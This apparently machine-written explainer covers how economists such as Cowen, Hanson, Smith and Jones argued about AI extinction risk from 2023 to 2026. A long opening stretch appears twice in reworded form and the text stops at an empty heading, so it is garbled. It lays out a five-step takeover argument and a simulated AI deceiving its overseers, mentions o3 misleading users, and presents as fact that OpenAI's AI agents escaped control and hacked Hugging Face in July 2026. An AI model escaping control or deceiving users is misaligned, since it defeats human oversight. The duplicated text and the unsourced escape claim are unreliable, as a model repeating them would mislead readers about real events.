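# How economists' positions on AI catastrophe shifted after the 2023 debates

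## What did economists and AI-risk writers argue about in 2023?

The debate over AI catastrophe is about whether advanced AI could kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the world from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the discussion forum LessWrong, has argued since the 2000s that it could and probably will. Few economists joined the debate at first, the main exception being Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who had long debated Yudkowsky. That changed after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In the spring of 2023, Hanson restated his case, and two other economists with large readerships publicly responded to the alarm: Tyler Cowen, also of George Mason and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, and Noah Smith, a former finance professor who writes the newsletter Noahpinion. Two bloggers who shared much of Yudkowsky's worry,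 Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, replied to Cowen within days. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worried about AI for quite different reasons.

### Terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. AI catastrophe is a wider term that covers very large loss of life or the collapse of civilisation, whether caused by AI or by people using it. P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, and the figure means little unless the person specifies the outcome and period it covers.

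Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ enough that in March 2023 Alexander thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, "sort of qualifies", while Smith doubted that programs of this kind brought AGI any closer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. People who expect a takeoff of days or weeks sometimes call it "foom".

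A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. An AI agent carries out long tasks using tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion, and in much of the 2023 exchange people failed to find each other's cruxes.

### The argument for catastrophe

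Yudkowsky wrote in a Time magazine opinion piece that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under conditions like those at the time, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He gave no date. Mowshowitz (2023), *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, set out the reasoning in a form meant to hold even if readers disagree about details. The argument, with the usual supporting ideas filled in, is as follows.

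1. Developers will build AI that is more intelligent than people, works faster and can make copies of itself.
2. Someone will give it a goal. Even if a passive, tool-like version is possible, people will turn it into an agent, as programmers were already trying to do with GPT.
3. For almost any ambitious goal, the surest way to succeed is to gain control of the future first. (The literature's name for this is instrumental convergence.)
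4. Nobody knows how to ensure that the goal leaves room for people. High intelligence can serve nearly any goal, and Mowshowitz expected the safety methods that work on weak systems to fail on powerful ones.
5. Greatly more powerful things take over from less powerful ones, and most of what such a system might want has no place for humans in it. Loss of control, followed by extinction, is therefore the default.

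Mowshowitz added that the argument does not need recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter, although he thought such scenarios likely too. In the third step, seizing control is the best strategy only if the system is able to do it. Mowshowitz simply asserted that it will be able to, and Hanson's objection is almost entirely to that claim.

Other sceptics offered psychological explanations for the worry. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes much of the fear of new technology to a preference for the status quo and a dislike of uncertainty. That might explain why some people find the argument appealing, but it doesn't refute any of the argument's five steps.

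### Hanson and Smith in early March

Hanson's *AI Risk, Again* (3 March 2023) accepted more of the AI-risk writers' view than his reputation as a sceptic might suggest. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition lasting about a decade at some point in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months, compared with every fifteen years or so today. He considered AI the most likely cause.

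Hanson rejected the "foom" scenario, in which one small venture stumbles on one extraordinarily potent innovation, keeps its rivals from using it, and grows from almost nothing to more powerful than the rest of the world put together, including all other AIs. The scenario also requires the resulting system to be a full agent that passes its owners' tests and then turns out to have goals nearly unrelated to their wishes. Hanson granted that all this was logically possible but thought it "crazy far" from prior experience. He expected control of AI to fail the way control of managers fails now. Managers take something extra at the expense of owners and customers, but competition keeps the loss tolerable. Even if AI doubled or quadrupled that loss, he thought, humans would still have a rich and growing future.

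Hanson therefore argued that work on controlling AI becomes useful once there are concrete systems to study, just as a person in the year 1500 could have done little to prepare for twentieth-century weapons. He also feared that regulation would halt progress, as he believed it had with nuclear power. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April essay for the magazine Quillette from which Panickssery (2023) posted extracts, he went further and attributed part of the fear to prejudice against "a metal mind".

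In a LessWrong thread titled *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, readers attributed the disagreement to a difference in method. Hanson extrapolated from historical trends, while his critics reasoned from a causal account of how advanced AI would behave. Both sides had little evidence, since Hanson's trends rest on three major transitions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and his critics were describing machines that nobody had built.

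*LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023) appeared a few days after Hanson's post and before GPT-4. In it, Smith made a narrower claim than either side of the older debate. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. Smith compared them to a fake hand at the end of a sleeve, because people meet a good talker and assume that the rest of a human-like mind is attached. An LLM of early 2023 ran only when somebody typed something, and it could not move money or hide its internet address unless engineers built it to do so.

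He then listed ways humanity might die quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, killer robots and mass suicide, and asked how a chatbot could cause each one. He argued that no sensible person would connect missiles to a chatbot. It could probably teach terrorists to make weapons, but only by repeating information they could find through a determined search of the literature. It might also persuade people to destroy themselves, but he noted that cults and despots already do that, and thought a rogue chatbot's first, lesser crimes would put everyone on guard.

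Several of Smith's readers objected that hardly anyone feared the chatbots of 2023, and that the worry was how fast AI was improving and what that would lead to. The objection is fair, and Smith had partly conceded it by writing that AGI "might kill us" and that nobody could know the odds. His reassurance therefore depended on the fact that the LLMs of the day did not act on their own and gave would-be killers nothing they could not get from a search engine.

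### Cowen's essay and the replies

Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution on 27 March, and The Free Press reprinted it in May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. In the reprint, Cowen (2023) described AI as "a truly major, transformational technological advance". He argued that Americans alive today have mostly lived in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no radical technological change, and that AI was about to end at least the second of those conditions.

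From there, Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about predictions of doom, treating every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also warned that long argument biases people toward gloom, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future. He then argued that the old stability was ending whatever anyone did, that international agreement was out of reach, and that a pause would give China the lead. Since upheaval was coming anyway, he thought society should at least get the benefits of more intelligence in return. He still favoured research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

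Smith (2023) called Cowen's essay very good the next day but disagreed with its premise, arguing that the world had been living through radical technological change for over a decade. By 30 March, *AI risks* (2023), a post on a personal blog, listed replies from Alexander, Smith and Mowshowitz, as well as Cowen's answer to Alexander.

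## What did economists and AI-risk writers argue about in 2023?

The debate over AI catastrophe is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the world from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the discussion forum LessWrong, has argued since the 2000s that it could and probably will. Few economists joined the debate at first. The main exception was Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who had long debated Yudkowsky. More joined after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In the spring of 2023, Hanson restated his case, and two other economists with large readerships responded publicly to the warnings: Tyler Cowen, also of George Mason and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, and Noah Smith, a former finance professor who writes the newsletter Noahpinion. Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz,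 two bloggers who shared much of Yudkowsky's worry, replied to Cowen within days. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worried about AI for different reasons.

### Terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. AI catastrophe is a wider term that covers very large loss of life or the collapse of civilisation, whether caused by AI itself or by people using it. P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe. The figure means little unless readers know which outcome and period it covers.

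Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and this mattered in March 2023, when Alexander thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, "sort of qualifies", while Smith doubted that programs of this kind brought AGI any closer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and a sudden, explosive takeoff is nicknamed "foom".

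An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. An AI agent carries out long tasks using tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion, and in much of the 2023 exchange people failed to find each other's cruxes.

### The argument for catastrophe

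Yudkowsky argued in a Time opinion piece that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under conditions like the present ones, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He gave no date. Mowshowitz set out the reasoning in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), in a form meant to hold even if readers disagree about details. With the usual supporting ideas filled in, the argument runs as follows.

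1. Developers will build AI that is more intelligent than people, works faster and can make copies of itself.
2. Someone will give it a goal. Even if a passive, tool-like version is possible, people will turn it into an agent, as programmers were already trying to do with GPT.
3. For almost any ambitious goal, the surest way to succeed is to gain control of the future first. (The literature's name for this is instrumental convergence.)
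4. Nobody knows how to ensure that the goal leaves room for people. High intelligence can serve nearly any goal, and Mowshowitz expected the safety methods that work on weak systems to fail on powerful ones.
5. Greatly more powerful things take over from less powerful ones, and most of what such a system might want has no place for humans in it. Loss of control, followed by extinction, is therefore the default.

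Mowshowitz added that the argument does not need recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become smarter, although he thought such scenarios likely too. In the third step, seizing control is the best strategy only if the system is able to do it. Mowshowitz simply wrote that it will be able to, and much of Hanson's objection is to that claim.

Other sceptics focused on the psychology of people who worried about AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes much of the fear of new technology to a preference for the status quo and a dislike of uncertainty. That might explain why some people find the argument appealing, but it doesn't refute any of the five steps.

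### Hanson and Smith in early March

In *AI Risk, Again*, published on 3 March, Hanson (2023) agreed more with people worried about AI than his reputation as a sceptic might suggest. He wrote that if past trends continue, some time in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years or so. He thought AI was the most likely cause.

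Hanson rejected the "foom" scenario, in which one small venture stumbles on an extraordinarily potent innovation, keeps its rivals from using it, and grows from almost nothing to more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs. The scenario also requires the resulting system to be a full agent that passes its owners' tests and then turns out to have goals nearly unrelated to their wishes. Hanson granted that all this was logically possible but thought it "crazy far" from prior experience. He expected control of AI to fail as control of managers fails now. Managers take something extra at the expense of owners and customers, and competition keeps the loss tolerable. Even if AI doubled or quadrupled that loss, he thought, humans would still have a rich and growing future.

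Hanson therefore argued that work on controlling AI becomes useful once there are concrete systems to study. A person in the year 1500, for example, could have done little to prepare for twentieth-century weapons. He also feared that regulation would halt progress, as he believed it mostly had with nuclear power. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an April essay for the magazine Quillette (extracted in Panickssery, 2023), he suggested that part of the fear was prejudice against "a metal mind".

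Readers in a LessWrong thread titled *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* attributed the disagreement to a difference in method. Hanson extrapolated from historical trends, while his critics reasoned from a causal account of how advanced AI would behave. Both had little evidence to draw on, since Hanson had only three past transitions as precedents (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and his critics were describing machines that nobody had built.

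*LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Smith, 2023), also from early March, before GPT-4, made a narrower claim than either side of the older debate. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Smith compared them to a fake hand at the end of a sleeve, because people who meet a good talker assume that the rest of a human-like mind is attached. LLMs at that time ran only when somebody typed something, and they could not move money or hide their internet address unless engineers built them to.

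He then listed ways humanity might die quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, killer robots and mass suicide, and asked how a chatbot could cause them. He argued that connecting missiles to a text generator would be a very foolish way to run a nuclear arsenal. A chatbot could probably teach terrorists to make weapons, but only by repeating what they could find through a determined search of the literature. It might persuade people to destroy themselves, but cults and despots already do that, and a rogue chatbot's first, lesser misdeeds would put everyone on guard.

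Several of Smith's readers objected that hardly anyone feared the chatbots of 2023, and that the worry was how fast AI was improving and what that would lead to. The objection is fair, and Smith had partly conceded it by writing that AGI "might kill us" and that nobody could know the odds. His reassurance therefore depended heavily on the facts that LLMs at the time did not act on their own and gave would-be killers little that a search engine did not.

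### Cowen's essay and the replies

Cowen published his essay on Marginal Revolution on 27 March, and The Free Press later reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023). The essay described AI as "a truly major, transformational technological advance". Cowen told his mostly American readers that nearly everyone alive today has lived in a bubble "outside of history", with the United States dominant and no radical technological change. He argued that AI was about to end at least the second of those conditions, the lack of radical technological change.

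From there, Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about predictions of doom, treating every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many. He also warned that long argument biases people toward gloom, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future. He then argued that the old stability is ending whatever anyone does, that international agreement is out of reach, and that waiting would risk a "more Chinese" version of the same problem. Since upheaval is coming anyway, he thought society should at least get the benefits of more intelligence. He still favoured research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme,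 Emergent Ventures.

The day after the essay appeared, Smith (2023) called it very good but disagreed with its premise, arguing that the world had already been living through radical technological change for over a decade. *AI risks* (2023), a blog post from 30 March, already links to replies by Alexander and Mowshowitz and to Cowen's answer to Alexander.

Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reduced the first stage of Cowen's argument to the claim that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, the outcome would also be radically uncertain, but that would not be reassuring. He also rejected listing a hundred things the aliens might want and concluding that the chance of death is 1%, since there is no reason to think the items are equally likely. To the argument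 that past inventions never wiped out humanity, he replied that each more intelligent species in the human line wiped out the one before it. He estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, without specifying a time period, and complained that "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

Alexander also argued, less convincingly, that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50% probability. His own objection to the list of aliens applies to this rule too, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. He also barely addressed the second stage of Cowen's essay, the claim that there is no safe option of standing still.

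Mowshowitz did address it. He agreed that nobody could stop the next model, and he considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. But he doubted that China could make real progress on its own and thought Cowen had given up on coordination too early. He wrote that even if racing were the better choice, people should acknowledge its downsides. To show that a risk can be worth taking and still be enormous, he gave figures that he expressly did not endorse: a 50% chance of death if America builds AGI quickly and 75% if China does. His answer on the first stage was the five-step argument above. He thought doom was the default and that a good future needed many things to go right.

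Leopold Aschenbrenner, a younger writer trained in economics, sought a middle position. His *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* compared "shut it all down" and "just go for it" to the two loud sides of the Covid years, and proposed a crash programme of alignment research modelled on the American vaccine effort. He expected AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever made, so he was closer to Yudkowsky on the stakes than on the remedy.

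### Cowen's request for a model

Cowen soon turned to a different complaint. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) gives a summary of his interview on the economics programme EconTalk, in which he argued that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribes the key passages. Cowen told Roberts that Covid and climate change have models whose assumptions anyone can inspect and which researchers then test against data, but that he could not find such a model for extinction by AI after some twenty years of discussion.

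Readers of the post offered candidates. One suggested a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which breaks the danger into a series of conditions that must all hold, but doubted that Cowen would like it. Another had built a small simulation in which alignment first improves, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds human oversight. He reported that Cowen agreed the simulation was cool but wasn't evidence. A third reader thought the request was misguided because a mathematical model of something so uncertain would be a "pretense of knowledge".

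That phrase belongs to Friedrich Hayek, the economist whom Cowen had invoked in March against the doomers. The reader had a point, because if nobody can foresee even the medium term, a model of it should not change anyone's mind much. But if a good model would have changed Cowen's mind, then his agnosticism was provisional and rested more on the lack of a tested model than on the unpredictability of history.

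### Acemoglu and the harms already under way

In 2023, Acemoglu worried about harms that AI could cause without becoming AGI. In *Power and Progress*, a history of technology published that May, he and fellow economist Simon Johnson argued that new machines enrich most people only when workers and citizens have enough power to claim a share. They thought companies were steering AI toward replacing and monitoring workers, and governments were steering it toward surveillance.

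Alexander had clashed with Acemoglu over AI before ChatGPT existed. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, the follow-up on Alexander's blog, part of the discussion was about whether narrow algorithms, which do one task, are really distinct from general intelligence. People who think they are can treat extinction as a separate and more remote subject than present harms, while people who doubt it will see today's systems as early versions of the dangerous kind. AI could harm workers under either view, so even if Acemoglu's case is entirely right, it does not settle how large the existential risk is.

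The table shows the positions in 2023. Of the people listed, only Alexander gave his own percentage estimate of the risk of extinction in these exchanges.

| | How capable would AI become? | How fast? | How dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Superhuman | No date; a sudden jump is possible | Everyone dies, most likely, if anyone builds it under present conditions |
| Mowshowitz | Far beyond humans in strength and speed | Rapid takeover once AI crosses a threshold | Existentially bad by default, though short of 99% certain |
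| Alexander | Above human level; GPT-4 already "sort of" AGI | Faster than most people had expected | 33% chance of extinction, no period given |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI as the most powerful weapon ever made | Soon enough to justify a crash programme | Grave, but open to a remedy short of a shutdown |
| Cowen | Transformational | Upheaval "pretty soon"; the longer term is unforeseeable | Extinction a "distant possibility"; no number |
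| Hanson | Able to dominate the world economy | A transition of about a decade, some time in the next few centuries | Extinction logically possible but very unlikely; ordinary control losses tolerable |
| Smith | LLMs only talk; AGI may never exist | No timetable | No plausible path to extinction from LLMs; AGI might kill us, odds unknowable |
| Acemoglu | Sceptical of claims about machine intelligence | No timetable; harms already under way | Lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power |

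## Why did Tyler Cowen declare AGI in 2025 and still doubt catastrophe?

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Cowen wrote the same day in the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, "I think it is AGI, seriously." In 2023 he had called AI transformational without claiming that it matched people, so his assessment of its abilities had risen as the models improved. But he wrote in the same post that AGI, on any definition, "is not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. He did not expect stock and bond prices to move much, since traders already knew that AI was progressing rapidly.

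### The claim about o3

Cowen told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He gave no definition of AGI, dismissed benchmarks ("blah blah blah"), and said he knew AGI when he saw it.

The test has some merit as a guard against shifting standards. Someone who years ago imagined AGI as a machine that could discuss law, write software and plan a journey ought to admit it when such a machine arrives. But the result depends on what each reader expected, so two people can ask o3 the same questions, get the same answers and disagree without either making a mistake. The test also covers only answers to questions, not whether a system can run a project for a month or pursue a goal against resistance. The 2023 argument for catastrophe depends on abilities of that kind.

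A day later Cowen restated the claim, relying less on the label. In a second post, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans, pretty much across the board". He admitted that people could trip it up, often with questions humans find simple, and said he didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

In *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, complained that Cowen had ignored existing definitions of AGI, including those of the people who coined the term. Marcus roughly stated the classic definition as AI that can do anything cognitive that a human can. He added that Cowen never explained why o3 met the bar when earlier models had not. He also cited o3's errors. Colin Fraser, another sceptic, had found that o3 added fairly large whole numbers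 correctly only about 87% of the time, a task that ordinary software performs perfectly. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, had published examples of o3 inventing things and misleading its users. Even Ethan Mollick, a business professor whom Marcus counts among the optimists, called o3 only "jagged" AGI, meaning that it was very good at some problems and poor at others that look similar.

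Cowen had already conceded most of the facts about errors. The remaining dispute was whether "general" means better than people on most topics or at least as good as people on all of them. o3 meets the first standard far more easily than the second. By July 2025 Cowen had moved toward a definition. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises interviews from a technology talk show, he argued that AGI had arrived under the "original definition", a system that passes the Turing test and matches experts on intellectual tasks. (In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.) Marcus would dispute the word "original", since he traces a more demanding definition to the people who coined the term.

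### Why Cowen expects slow effects

Cowen expects change to be slow, but not because he doubts the technology. He wrote in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, in early 2025, that his optimism about the models matched a weighted average of what people in the field told him. In July he rejected a widely shared study that found AI tools made experienced programmers about a fifth slower. He objected that it had only 16 data points and that the one participant with prior AI experience had become faster. He also reported that AI had halved his preparation time for podcasts.

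Cowen set out the economic reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at the 2024 Progress Conference. Patel asked why "cost disease" would still apply in a world with abundant machine intelligence. Cost disease is the tendency of services such as teaching and nursing, where output per worker barely rises, to grow more expensive as wages rise elsewhere, and so to take up more of what people spend. Cowen answered that it is one case of a broader problem. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, suddenly becomes plentiful, "the other constraints in your system become a lot more binding" (quoted on a personal blog, Assistant Village Idiot, 2025). Each further unit of intelligence adds less, and the scarce inputs become more valuable. Economists formalize this idea in weak-links models.

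Cowen thinks the scarce inputs are mostly people and institutions. In July 2025 he compared AI to better workplace practices, which economists identified decades ago and many organisations still haven't adopted. Most jobs also involve some contact with the physical world, and he thought useful robots were far off. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that by January 2026 he classed roughly half the American economy as slow-moving, naming government, non-profits, higher education and healthcare. He made a similar case to Joel Hellermark, founder of the software company Sana, in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, arguing that the main obstacle is adoption rather than a shortage of intelligence.

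Marcus's evidence suggests that unreliability also slows adoption, a reason to which Cowen gives less weight. A firm cannot hand its accounts to a system that gets one sum in eight wrong, however good it is at other things. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If human institutions are what slows adoption, it will stay slow even as the models improve. But if unreliability is a large part of the cause, adoption will speed up as models become more dependable, and the calm after April 2025 is a poor guide to what comes next.

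### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen estimated in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* that AI will raise economic growth by "half a percentage point a year", a figure he called "very much a guess". The TBPN summary of July 2025 gives the increase as half a point "per quarter", but the same site's summary of January 2026 gives it as half a point on annual growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reposted a description of a keynote Cowen gave in 2026, which has growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%. That matches what Cowen wrote, so the quarterly figure is either a slip of the tongue or a summariser's mistake.

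After thirty years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year is about 16% bigger than one growing at 2%. An extra half point every quarter means growth of about 4% a year, which makes the economy about 80% bigger than the 2% one over the same period. If the growth rate itself rose by half a point each quarter, it would pass 10% within about four years, which is close to the explosive growth that Cowen was arguing against.

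Cowen wrote that with compounding, half a percentage point of extra growth a year makes the world "very different a few decades out". After thirty years, output would be about 16% higher, which is a lot of money but would not obviously make a country very different. He may have in mind changes that measured output misses, such as which jobs exist and who has status.

The slow half of the economy can't explain the whole estimate either. If that half gained nothing from AI, the other half would need to grow only one percentage point faster to raise overall growth by half a point. So Cowen must expect software, finance, law and manufacturing to adopt AI slowly too, or to run into limits of their own.

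AI can disrupt many people's lives even if it has only a modest effect on growth. Fortune (2026) reported that Cowen told a summit in New York in May 2026, "AI will not bring mass unemployment, but it will change most jobs." He thought lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners had more to fear than truck drivers, because they had spent decades on credentials that AI devalues. Earlier that year Citrini Research, an investment research firm, had described a scenario in which AI pushed unemployment above 10% and set off a financial crisis in 2028. Cowen called it "incorrect right off the bat", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026).

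### Does a quiet AGI count against catastrophe?

If Cowen is right that AGI arrived in April 2025, its first year brought no general upheaval. Whether that should reassure someone about extinction depends on what they had expected a system like o3 to do.

Suppose a reader put the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 20% before o3. She also thought a system of this kind had a 10% chance of causing obvious upheaval within a year if the world was heading for catastrophe, and no chance if it was safe. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, a quiet year lowers her 20% to about 18%. If she had put the chance of early upheaval at 90%, her estimate would fall to about 2%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a calm year is strong evidence against the view that human-level AI would transform the world at once, and weak evidence against views that didn't predict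 immediate change.

Most of the risk writers were in the second group, at least with respect to o3. Marcus thought o3 fell short of AGI because it made mistakes no competent person would make. The risk writers cared less about the label than about the fact that o3 was not the kind of system they had warned about. Mowshowitz's five-step argument concerns AI that pursues goals in the world and can seize control, not a model that answers hard questions very well and then stops. Some of these critics think Cowen is an excellent guide to a future in which AI levels off near human ability and remains a tool, but they object that he applies the same conclusions to a future in which it doesn't.

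Cowen's declaration of AGI therefore supports his doubts about catastrophe less than it first appears to. AGI in his sense, arriving without upheaval, refutes the idea that AGI must bring upheaval, which some people held, including those who expected human-level AI to turn into superintelligence within days. It does not refute the claim that much more capable agents would be dangerous. The year without upheaval would be much stronger evidence against that claim if "AGI" meant a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can, including research on better AI, but Marcus's examples are good evidence that o3 was not such a system.

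Cowen fairly complains in return that if each new model turns out harmless and the danger always lies in the next one, no observation will ever count against the worriers. He asked how much smarter they had expected AGI to be partly to hold them to their earlier expectations, and by 2026 he was trying another way to hold them to account.

### Asking worriers to bet

In August 2026 Cowen challenged people who fear AI catastrophe to show it in their investments. Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) opens with a reply from the British science writer Tom Chivers. In his median scenario, AI would boost the economy enormously, so he thought betting on a market fall would be a terrible idea. He also saw a real chance that AI would kill everyone, which would make the bet pointless.

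Cowen answered that a person can hold shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that are far out of the money. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. When that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only in a crash. He argued that many, perhaps most, of the bad scenarios would cause great alarm well before everyone dies, giving the owner time to cash in. Few worriers were buying puts, and he suggested that perhaps deep down they sense that AI will have significant downsides but "it really won't be that bad after all".

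The argument works only if catastrophe gives investors some warning. Suppose someone puts the risk at 2% a year and thinks one catastrophe in four would crash the market early enough for the money to be useful. Catastrophe would then make puts pay off once in 200 years, so, ignoring ordinary crashes, they must return 200 times their price to break even. Someone who expects a sudden takeover would put the odds of a useful warning even lower. Declining to buy puts is therefore as consistent with a sincere belief in sudden doom as with a secret belief that all will be fine.

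Others responded by pointing to their own investments. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reported that the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. If AI capability is rising fast, shares in the companies that supply it rise too, whatever happens later. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, valued the stock market on a doomer's assumptions at about 20 times expected earnings, roughly the multiple at which the S&P 500 traded.

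A simplified formula shows how that can happen. If companies pay out all their profits, the price-to-earnings ratio is 1/(r + h − g), where r is the return investors require, h is the yearly chance that profits stop for good, and g is the growth of profits. With r at 7%, h at 0 and g at 2%, the ratio is 20. If AI is productive enough to raise g to 5% but dangerous enough to raise h to 3%, the ratio is still 20.

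Cowen has also used market prices as evidence for his own side. In July 2025 he pointed out that Nvidia was worth $4 trillion while nearly everything else traded at normal multiples of earnings, and concluded that investors expected no rapid transformation. But a boom with a serious risk of ruin would also produce normal multiples, because expected growth would raise stock prices and the risk would lower them. Interest rates are better evidence for him, as Shapira conceded under the heading "Where Cowen Has Me". People who expect to be either much richer or dead have less reason to save, so both prospects push rates up.

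*You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, a column in Hindustan Times, described the call for accountability as understandable but the bets as hard to place. Investors had begun to price in the milder dangers, and fear of AI-enabled hacking had helped shares in the security firm CrowdStrike more than double in six months. But insurers were excluding AI damage from their policies because they did not know how to price it. Protection against extinction would be worthless because no one would be alive to pay or collect.

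Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, bet Yudkowsky in 2017 that AI would not wipe out humanity before 2030. Caplan paid his stake at the start, since Yudkowsky could not collect after winning. If people are still here in 2030, Yudkowsky owes him twice the sum, adjusted for inflation. In early 2023, Caplan also bet that AI would not be able to earn As on his economics exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A within months, and he conceded. He admitted that he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but this did not commit him to any new view about doom. His bet with Yudkowsky still has more than three years to run.

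### Did Cowen's estimate of the danger move?

Cowen's own statements up to August 2026 suggest that he did not become more worried about catastrophe. He gave no probability of extinction in 2023 or in his post about puts, so there are no figures to compare. But his statement that "it really won't be that bad" is if anything more relaxed than the "radical agnosticism" he recommended in 2023, since an agnostic would not claim to know how bad it will be. His view of policy was stable too. In March 2026 he argued in a Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", that the government should resist the temptation to put brakes on AI when America's enemies won't.

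In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. This was the first in a series of such reports that The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes. Cowen's August post about the worriers' portfolios did not mention any of this.

In September, Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author on Marginal Revolution, published a post on the blog titled *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026). He quoted at length the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who believes that the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of machine intelligence, "has already started". Tabarrok alone wrote the post, though readers could easily take it as a sign that Cowen had changed his mind.

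Marcus's position also changed little. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejected a former Anthropic researcher's warning that humanity might not survive the next five years, but insisted that AI was already doing harm and carried many real risks. He and Cowen disagree sharply about how capable these systems are, but neither expects them to kill everyone soon.

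Joshua Gans, an economist who had been on the optimistic side of the debate, did change his mind. He had argued that society should wait for evidence of real harm before slowing AI down, and then act on it. On 30 August, after reading an independent analysis of the Hugging Face incident, he wrote in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that the moment had come much faster than he had imagined and that there were no good options for dealing with it.

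## How much extinction risk would a standard growth model accept?

In May 2023 Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, presented a model that took the chance of extinction by AI as given. He asked how much of that risk a society should accept in return for much faster growth. Cowen had called for a different kind of mathematical model in 2023, one that explained how the extinction would come about. Jones gave his talk at Markus' Academy, an online lecture series at Princeton, which posted a summary. The full working is in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*. American Economic Review: Insights published the final version, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in December 2024.

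Jones thought AI might raise living standards more than electricity did and also be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He expected the two to go together, since an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind most able to do great harm. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and reported that the chance was very small. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) asked how small a chance of catastrophe is small enough, which he called the Oppenheimer question.

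### What a year of life is worth

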